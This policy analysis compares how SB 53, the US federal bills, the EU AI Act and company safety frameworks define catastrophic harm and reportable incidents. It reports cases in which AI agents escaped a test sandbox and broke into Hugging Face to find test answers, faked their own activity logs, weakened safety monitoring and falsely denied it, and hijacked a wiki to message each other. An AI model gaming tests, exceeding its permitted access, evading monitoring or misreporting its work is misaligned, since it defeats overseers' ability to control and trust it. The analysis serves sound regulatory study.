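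The other definitions classify the five incidents differently. The Chinese proposal for AI emergencies starts at billions of dollars in damage, so it would count at least four of them. Bostrom and Cirkovic give a loss of $10 trillion as a clear case of a global catastrophe and a loss of $10 billion as an example of too little. NotPetya, the worst of the five, caused roughly $10 billion in damage. On the scale in Saeri and colleagues' survey, it falls into the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic".

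The attacks on Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare are perhaps the best known on American critical infrastructure, yet SB 53 would probably exclude both even if a model had acted entirely alone. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported that the Change Healthcare attack had directly affected patient care. Cryptocurrency thefts reach SB 53's threshold much more easily. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. This loss of property in a single incident would be severe enough for SB 53, even though the exchange covered the loss and its customers kept their money. Such thefts are not rare. *AI Sharpens Cat-and-Mouse Hacking Battle as Companies Strengthen Defenses* (Sterling, Rhodes and Ersen, 2026) mentions a record theft at Binance, another exchange. A definition based on property damage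 therefore covers stolen money well but tends to miss harm such as delayed medical treatment.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign that used its Claude model. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but China denied involvement. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation. The model also made mistakes, such as labelling public information it had found as secret.

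Whether the human oversight was "meaningful" depends on how one measures it. People performed a small share of the actions, but they chose the targets and approved the most important steps. A manager who approves five decisions and leaves the rest to employees is still supervising them, so SB 53 would probably not have covered the campaign even if it had been in force. The harm was also not the kind the law covers, since nobody is known to have died and the stolen information would have counted only if it was property worth more than $1 billion.

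By autumn 2026, AI-assisted attacks had become common enough for governments to issue public warnings. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September, which it attributed partly to cheap, capable open models and illegal resellers of access to other models. On 5 December the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) of largely automated campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors. In the title, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence, because an executive order directs agencies to use the new term (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

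Much of the activity involved ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI models to automate security tests. It makes attacks quicker and requires little expertise. In a November alert, the FBI reported that some attackers gained privileged access to a victim's systems in under three hours, and that attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thought AI would probably help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

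The known harm from these attacks is still far below every threshold for catastrophe. Stolen personal data can ruin someone's finances, but 67,000 records are a small fraction of the about 190 million in the Change Healthcare attack. The total is uncertain because governments have released few figures. The FBI gave no incident count, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). When Greig asked about CISA's alert for *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026), an agency spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches.

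People can also easily blame AI for harm it did not cause. In mid-November, several outages hit the United States within a few days, including an hours-long nationwide halt to flights and problems at major banks. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to the tool, and officials attributed most of them to technical faults. A regulator who saw only the effects could not have known whether an attack or a faulty software update had caused them.

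SB 53 would exclude most of these attacks even if they had been more harmful. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. Many attackers use open models that may have been trained with too little computation to count as frontier models. ARTEX is not a model, so the law places no duties on its author. The author removed it from the software site GitHub on 8 October, but this did little to stop its spread. Of 8,427 installations that researchers later found exposed to the internet, 7,596 first appeared after the removal, although some belonged to security researchers.

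The oversight condition may exclude fewer attacks in future. Supervising a model takes time, and defenders are becoming faster. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organisations to isolate affected systems automatically and have staff review the response afterwards. Attackers who wait for a person to approve each step may lose access before they can act. If they respond by letting the model run unsupervised, their attacks will come under SB 53 for a reason unrelated to how much harm they cause. AI agents have already breached systems without being told to, and those incidents fit the clause better than anything criminals are known to have done.

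In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts usually use that phrase for a probability of about 80% to 90%. But the forecast doesn't specify how severe the attack would be, and it would come true if such malware locked one computer system at a small water company. It can't be compared with the estimates in Saeri and colleagues' survey because those concerned far greater harm.

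### Whether a cyberattack could be an existential catastrophe

A cyberattack could plausibly be a global catastrophe. In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, modelled a major attack on financial payment systems and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The most severe version of the scenario would cost $16 trillion, which is more than Bostrom and Cirkovic's $10 trillion figure. In October 2026 the G7 finance ministers approved exercises that simulate AI-enabled attacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*).

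The case that a cyberattack could be an existential catastrophe is much weaker, because the loss would have to be permanent. Software can be restored from copies, and people can run many systems by hand for a while. When a cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment manually. Even a permanent worldwide loss of electricity would probably not kill everyone, since about 700 million people already live without it.

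The best argument that an AI-enabled cyberattack could be catastrophic is that AI could prevent recovery. After an ordinary attack, the attackers eventually stop and engineers repair the damage. A large number of AI agents could keep attacking as fast as people made repairs, and could also target the factories and communication networks needed for those repairs. Some equipment, such as large transformers, can take years to replace even in normal times. If power, water and food distribution failed in most countries for a year, billions of people might die, and the survivors might face the same attackers whenever they tried to rebuild.

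One weakness of this scenario is that the agents also need electricity and working computers. An attack that kept every power grid down would eventually disable the machines running it, unless the agents controlled their own power stations, which would require far more than hacking ability. The scenario also assumes that attackers would keep their advantage. The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can change them, but adds that they need investment and clear direction to benefit from this. That is compatible with Chismon's view that attackers will gain more in the short term. Yet the NCSC has also published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and nobody can be sure that an advantage based on today's models will last.

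Other routes to an existential catastrophe use hacking as one step among several. An attack might trigger a false alarm in a country's nuclear warning system and start a war, or a model might escape its developer's control and steal the money and computing power it needed to take over. A small group could use control of a country's networks to make a dictatorship permanent. Hacking might be essential in all of these cases, but each would also depend on something else, such as nuclear weapons, the model's goals or the loyalty of an army. The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's thought experiment likewise depends on society already being weak.

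Under the expected-value definition from Cotton-Barratt and Ord, the disagreement is about how likely civilisation is to recover. If an attack leaves a 95% chance of full recovery, and the future is worthless otherwise, it removes 5% of the future's expected value, far less than the 50% or 90% that Greaves suggests as a threshold for existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks that AI agents would block any recovery might put the chance at 5%, in which case the same attack removes 95% of the expected value and is an existential catastrophe. The two sides could still agree about the immediate damage, such as how many power stations fail on the first day.

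## Reportable incidents and near misses

A developer can assess the risk of an incident killing 51 people before it happens. But if the developer has to report an incident only after 51 people have died, the report comes too late to save them and gives officials little information they couldn't get from the news. Suppose a model escapes from its test environment in May, June and July, getting further each time, and in August it shuts down a hospital network and 60 patients die. Officials would get three reports before anyone was hurt if the developer had to report escapes, but only one, in August, if it had to report catastrophes.

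A developer may also not know how dangerous an escape was until someone investigates it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that incident reporting is meant to produce this information, so a law shouldn't require developers to have it before they report.

### Critical safety incidents in California

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois define the term the same way. Three of the four require actual harm. The table compares the four kinds with those in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill that starts from the same list but removes two of the conditions.

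| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them | Only if this results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Only once the harm has occurred | Only once the harm has occurred |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | Always |
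| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No injury needed, but the incident must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 |

California's threshold of one bodily injury is low. A developer would have to report an incident in which a model evaded control and used a robot to break someone's wrist. But if spies copied the weights of the world's most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone used the copy to hurt people, and by then it might be impossible to tell whose model had been used.

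The 24-hour deadline has a similar gap. It applies only to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so the event must already be one of the four kinds. A model that has just escaped and is breaking into a hospital's computers may pose an imminent risk, but if it has neither hurt nor deceived anyone, the deadline doesn't apply. This is odd, because the Legislature wrote in its findings (in the text from AGORA) that reporting should help the government respond if models develop threatening new capabilities.

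The reports can be very short. California's form covers the date, a plain description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

### The federal bills

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act went further than California by not requiring actual harm for an incident to be reportable, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. However, it left out deception, which the FRONTIER Act put back. Under the draft, a developer might not have had to report a model that switched off the developer's monitoring and lied about it but never left the developer's servers.

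The draft kept California's reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, as would the FRONTIER Act. The bill does not define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a model that leaves its test environment for a few seconds before someone stops it. Its definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with a "cyber weapon", which would cover some of the human-directed attacks that California's definition leaves out.

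### Serious incidents in the EU

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

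All four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU AI Act require harm, though a breach of fundamental rights need not injure anyone. For high-risk systems, the Act generally gives companies 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets the same deadlines for these providers and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

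The shortest deadline, two days, applies to irreversible disruption, which takes the longest to recognise. Two days after an attack on a power grid, engineers may not know whether they can repair it. A company that waits to find out will miss the deadline, while one that reports at once will often report something that turns out not to qualify. Taken literally, "irreversible" would exclude almost everything, since people can rebuild even a destroyed power station. It would be simpler to require companies to report any serious disruption and say in a later update whether it is permanent.

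### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The only route out of the test environment was a service for downloading software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they had worked out that it might store the test answers.

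Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that the agents also accessed four other services. Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited.

In California, this leaves only the category for deception. KQED reports that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. In July, Arnold and Llerena also doubted whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. There is less reason to doubt it now, because a later investigation by the research organisation METR found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according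 to Mission Local.

The remaining condition is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to meet, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, and a break-in without injuries is far less serious than 50 deaths. One could reasonably argue that the incident met the condition, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both without anyone asking them to. But a developer that didn't want to report the incident would also have had a respectable argument.

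State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It probably would have, since it included autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and critical failures of a developer's controls, and did not require deception. But the bill also required the incident to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed that point under SB 1047 too. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily. It has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

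This would have been an easier case under the federal bills, because the models had clearly escaped OpenAI's control. In Europe, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks fits the breach well, if the AI Act applies to the test at all.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions another OpenAI case, in which an agent accessed a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the breach happened in June but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

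The harm seems far too small for SB 53 to require a report, unless the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. The federal bills would probably have covered the breach as a loss of control, but the report would have gone to an American agency, so the deadline would have been of little use to Australia unless someone also had to notify Australia. It is also unclear how much sooner any report would have arrived, because the American deadlines start on the day the developer discovers the incident.

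In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay. Because the wiki was abandoned, it is hard to see which of the four harms in Article 3(49) the takeover caused. OpenAI may have treated it as a cybersecurity breach, or preferred to report too much rather than too little.

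| Case | Known harm | SB 53 | Federal bills, if in force | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and the German wiki | A dormant website taken over | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | OpenAI filed a report |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | Minor direct effects | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Doubtful; the effects were in Australia |
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | A break-in and stolen credentials | Unclear | Reportable | Depends on the research exemption |
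| Anthropic's model and three organisations | Unauthorised access | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable | Depends on the research exemption |

Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Probably none of the 19 injured anyone, in which case California required a report only where an agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. Two more cases, which OpenAI described on 20 October, come closer than most to meeting that condition. According to ABC News, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. If it was benign, the incident may not have shown increased catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would have had to settle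 whether it was benign before it knew whether a report was due.

### The European investigations and the research exemption

The European Commission has questioned AI providers directly as well as relying on incident reports. The questions it sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October may lead to formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc. Constantin reported that the first such requests went to providers of the most advanced models worldwide and asked, among other things, whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

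The dispute over the AI Act's research exemption also affects reporting. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model that it never released.

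There are at least two replies. The first is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so if OpenAI was already selling it in the EU, its duties for that model had begun. The second, which is weaker than it looks, is that Article 2(8) excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world system. The Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its models inside.

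If the exemption does apply, the EU will receive the least information about the most important models. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be more capable than their public ones and often to run with fewer safeguards. A model could then escape a dozen times during testing, and the company wouldn't have to report anything until the model had gone on sale and done some harm.

### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

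Airlines learned the value of reporting near misses after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

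The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs it so that people do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that could suspend their licences. The reports are confidential, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

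A near miss helps prevent later accidents only if someone acts on it. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments shut off the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, so it suffered no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send out new instructions, but the instructions did not reach other plants in time. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

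American nuclear plants must tell the regulator within eight hours about certain events that "could have prevented the fulfillment of" a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor. They must report these events even if no one was hurt, and they don't have to estimate how many people might have died. Legislators could similarly require AI developers to report any failure of a safeguard that their own safety frameworks rely on. The Hugging Face breach would qualify, since the test environment was supposed to keep the models off the internet. Developers could avoid reporting by listing fewer safeguards, so regulators would have to set a minimum.

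OpenAI had a near miss comparable to the United crew's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a technical report in which the company admitted it had missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. A near-miss rule might have helped with the signs that staff saw but did not act on, because reporting an event to a regulator makes it harder to ignore. It would not have helped with the signs that nobody noticed unless the law also required better monitoring.

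### Too many reports

The usual objection to a low threshold is that regulators would receive more reports than they could use. Models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena mention METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt were reportable, a large developer might file thousands of reports a year, and regulators could miss the one that mattered, especially in an office as small as the EU's 36-person evaluation unit.

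Reading the reports is probably the smaller problem. If developers sent 10,000 short reports a year and each took ten minutes to read, that would be about 1,700 hours of work, roughly one full-time job. Investigating them would take far longer, but officials would investigate only a few. The 19 cases published by OpenAI, one of the largest developers, are a small number, although the company chose which cases to publish and a legal duty would produce more.

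To reduce the reporting burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could send urgent notices only for the most severe events and combine the rest into periodic, anonymised reports. Regulators could also drop a type of event from the list once they understood it well, which requires a power to change the rules without a new statute. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven separate design choices, along with who reports, whether they stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. Regulators can therefore combine a low reporting threshold with a relaxed deadline.

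The more serious danger is that developers would monitor their models less, because a company that has to report every escape it detects could reduce its reports that way instead of making its models safer. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes a warning that rules which discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed. In aviation, the solution was to protect people who report promptly. A similar rule for AI could waive fines for near misses that developers report on time but keep them for those they conceal. It should probably still let victims sue the developer, because Hugging Face did nothing to cause the break-in and had to stop it by itself.

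## From a definition of harm to a threshold for a model

Developers cannot work out which safeguards a model needs from a severity threshold such as SB 53's, which is more than 50 deaths, because they cannot measure deaths in a laboratory test. Testers can check whether a model can break into a replica of a company's network, but someone must then estimate how that ability changes the chance of more than 50 deaths.

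Setting a capability threshold in the way Koessler and colleagues recommend, with the help of a risk threshold, takes five steps.

1. Choose the harm, for example a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people.
2. Set an acceptable probability for it.
3. Model the routes to the harm, and estimate how likely each one is with and without the AI model.
4. Find the capability that would push the probability above the limit.
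5. Choose a test that shows whether a model has that capability.

The second step is the most political. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear regulation, in which a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Whoever sets a similar limit for AI has to decide how to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, how much safeguards may cost, and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make these choices. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act contains such a number, so AI companies currently make these choices themselves.

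### A worked example with invented numbers

The usual measure of what a model adds to a risk is added expected harm:

Added expected harm = Σ (p<sub>AI</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) × S

Here p<sub>AI</sub> is the probability that a scenario occurs within a year if the model is available, p<sub>0</sub> is the probability if it is not, and S is the scenario's severity. Σ sums the results over all the scenarios. The table uses invented numbers for a developer considering three kinds of cyberattack.

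| Scenario | Deaths | Chance per year without the model | Chance per year with it | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown of a hospital network | 60 | 2% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Week-long power cut in a city | 200 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| Attack on several cities' water supplies | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 1.0 |

The model adds 3.4 expected deaths a year. It also adds about 3.3 percentage points to the chance of an attack that kills more than 50 people, ignoring years with two attacks. If a regulator allowed an increase of at most one percentage point, the model would need better safeguards.

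To turn the limit into a capability threshold, the developer has to break a scenario into steps. Attackers who want to shut down the hospitals must break in, move through the network to the computers that run the wards, and disable the backups. Suppose one group tries each year, and without AI the three steps succeed 40%, 20% and 25% of the time. Multiplying these gives the 2% in the table. With the model, the rates are 50%, 40% and 25%, which gives 5%.

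Most of the increase comes from moving through the network, so that is the ability to test. The other two scenarios use up 0.32 of the permitted percentage point, which leaves 0.68 for the hospitals. The chance of a successful hospital attack can therefore rise only from 2% to 2.68%. If the model's help with the other steps stays the same, the capability threshold is a success rate of about 21% for moving through the network, barely above what the group manages alone.

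The developer could then test how far people get into a copy of a hospital network with and without the model. The copy may lack staff who might notice an intruder in a real hospital, so even a careful test measures something slightly different from the probability in the calculation.

If the severity line were 1,000 deaths and the limit stayed at one percentage point, only the attack on water supplies would count. It adds 0.02 points, a fiftieth of the limit, so the same model would pass without any new safeguards. A regulator who wanted to stop the model would also have to lower the permitted probability, so a rule needs both a severity line and a probability limit.

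Anterola and colleagues use a more detailed version of the formula, in which the expected harm from each type of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. If ten groups attack the hospitals instead of one, each with the original 2% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks rises tenfold, even though the attackers are no more skilled. A developer that tests only how skilled its model makes an attacker would miss this increase.

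### Losses with a heavy tail

How much the severity line matters depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution this happens slowly, so extreme losses remain possible. A common example is a power law, in which the chance of a loss L above x is

P(L > x) = C × x<sup>−a</sup>

where C is a constant and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. If a is 1, doubling the size of the loss halves the chance of exceeding it.

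Suppose AI causes a loss above $1 billion every two years on average, and the frequency of larger losses falls as a power law with exponent a. If a is 1, moving the line from $1 billion to $500 billion makes qualifying events 500 times rarer, or about one every 1,000 years. If a is 0.7, it makes them about 77 times rarer (500<sup>0.7</sup> ≈ 77), or about one every 155 years. If losses instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of $1 billion, a $500 billion loss would practically never happen, and a developer with the higher line would have nothing to assess.

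A company that uses the $500 billion line can leave out almost all of the events that a law with a $1 billion line would cover, but a much smaller share of the expected damage. Among losses between $1 billion and $10 trillion, those above $500 billion account for about a third of the expected total at a = 1 and nearly two-thirds at a = 0.7. So it can be sensible for a company to spend most of its safety budget on the largest disasters, and for a law to require it to assess the smaller ones too.

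Heavy tails are also a problem for the formula for added expected harm. When a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless someone assumes a maximum loss. At a = 0.7, raising that maximum from $10 trillion to $100 trillion roughly doubles the expected loss. The estimate can therefore depend mostly on the largest scenario included.

Nobody knows the exponent for AI. In 2010, Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for data breaches, but they measured the number of personal records lost rather than the loss in dollars. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails. In his model, an AI system is stable until some parameter, such as the resources behind it, passes a critical value. The system then jumps to a very different state and causes large losses. Under certain assumptions,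 these losses follow something like a power law. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, since Perrier acknowledges that other tails are possible depending on how the parameter varies, and he does not estimate an exponent from data.

### What the companies mean by severe harm

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The financial figure is at least 200 times SB 53's, and it includes lost business as well as property. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many lesser harms.

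| Source | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage |
| xAI, as scored in 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
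| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Severe scale" | "Severe scale" |
| Anthropic's weapons thresholds, April 2026 | "Catastrophic damages" | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Meta, as scored in 2025 | A list of outcomes | A list of outcomes, such as widespread fraud |

Anthropic's first policy used figures similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still a voluntary framework for managing "catastrophic risks", but the chemical and biological weapons thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote from its April 2026 version use words rather than numbers. The lower threshold refers to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and the upper one to damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". So in one policy, "catastrophic" covers both a weapon that might kill a few thousand people and one that might kill tens of millions.

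A 2025 paper by Google DeepMind researchers defined severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. This wording closely matches the definition of global catastrophic risk in the American Act of 2022. If it means the same thing, the threshold is far higher than OpenAI's. Outside experts reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, and found that the argument did not define severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore defines it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

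Meta and xAI differ even more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta includes among its catastrophic outcomes an automated attack that compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Such an attack could affect a single company and cost much less than $1 billion. xAI uses the same figures as the July 2025 draft of SB 53, more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion, but applies them only to weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

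### Complying with a lower severity line

Suppose a company designs its safety framework for harms that kill thousands of people, and its model could help someone kill 200 people with a nerve agent. The framework might not treat this as severe harm, but SB 53 requires a large developer to assess it. The company can lower its own threshold or write a second document for SB 53.

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The document uses the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion and warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation of its approach.

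The governance framework refers only to "fatalities", while SB 53 counts both deaths and serious injuries. An attack that killed ten people and seriously injured 60 would therefore exceed SB 53's threshold but not the framework's. The difference probably doesn't matter, because OpenAI gives the figure only as an example and also commits to managing catastrophic risks as California defines them.

OpenAI's framework covers more cyberattacks than California's definition of catastrophic risk, since it includes models that make attacks easier for malicious people, whether or not anyone supervises the model. SB 53 requires developers to follow their published frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that a breach can cost up to $1 million. OpenAI may therefore have a legal duty in California to address human-directed cyberattacks, even though the state's definition leaves them out. A competitor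 whose framework copied only the statutory definition would not have this duty.

The EU's Code also requires risk tiers for manipulation, but OpenAI's public summary has none. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The full version sent to the EU's AI Office may contain more detail.

The two OpenAI documents have very different severity lines but almost the same capability thresholds. The governance framework's top tier for cyberattacks repeats the "Critical" level of the Preparedness Framework, and its middle tier closely follows the "High" level. If OpenAI had derived these thresholds from the severity line, lowering the line from hundreds of billions of dollars to $1 billion should have lowered at least some of them. One capability threshold might suit both lines, because a model that can break into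 many well-protected systems could cause a loss of almost any size. But neither document includes a calculation to show that it does.

### The "Critical" threshold in use

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its highest cyber threshold, "Critical", for the first time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that internal tests could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached it. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, monitored its use, and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) added that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to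 Astra*.

The August announcements contain no estimate of how many people Astra might kill or how likely that was. OpenAI took precautions based on what the model could do, while the test results were still uncertain. Capability thresholds have the advantage of allowing this, whereas a rule that required the company to first estimate the probability of 50 deaths might have delayed the precautions by weeks.

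The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of human influence over governments might be impossible to remedy, but it would probably fail the measurability criterion because nobody has a good way to measure it before a model is released.

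### Scores for 12 company frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

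Companies scored lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes most of the steps from a definition of harm to a threshold, and none scored above 28%. Some described how bad an outcome would have to be, but none combined this with a maximum probability. Most capability thresholds relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" that don't specify how much uplift is meaningful. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a limit on how often people get around them.

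These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with excellent unwritten practices would score badly, and one with incompetent auditors could score well just for having them. The researchers acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that scoring requires judgement, so the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. They point out that AI risk management is much younger than the benchmark industries. That is a weaker explanation for the finding about probabilities, because a company can state how much risk it would accept without decades of accident records.

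SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. It penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer could be fined for breaking a promise to keep the added chance of a catastrophe below 0.1% a year, but probably not for breaking a promise to keep risk "acceptable". A minimum threshold that applied to every company would reduce the disadvantage of making a specific promise.

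### A common minimum for cyberattacks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds too. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum to make the companies' thresholds comparable. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not more lenient ones.

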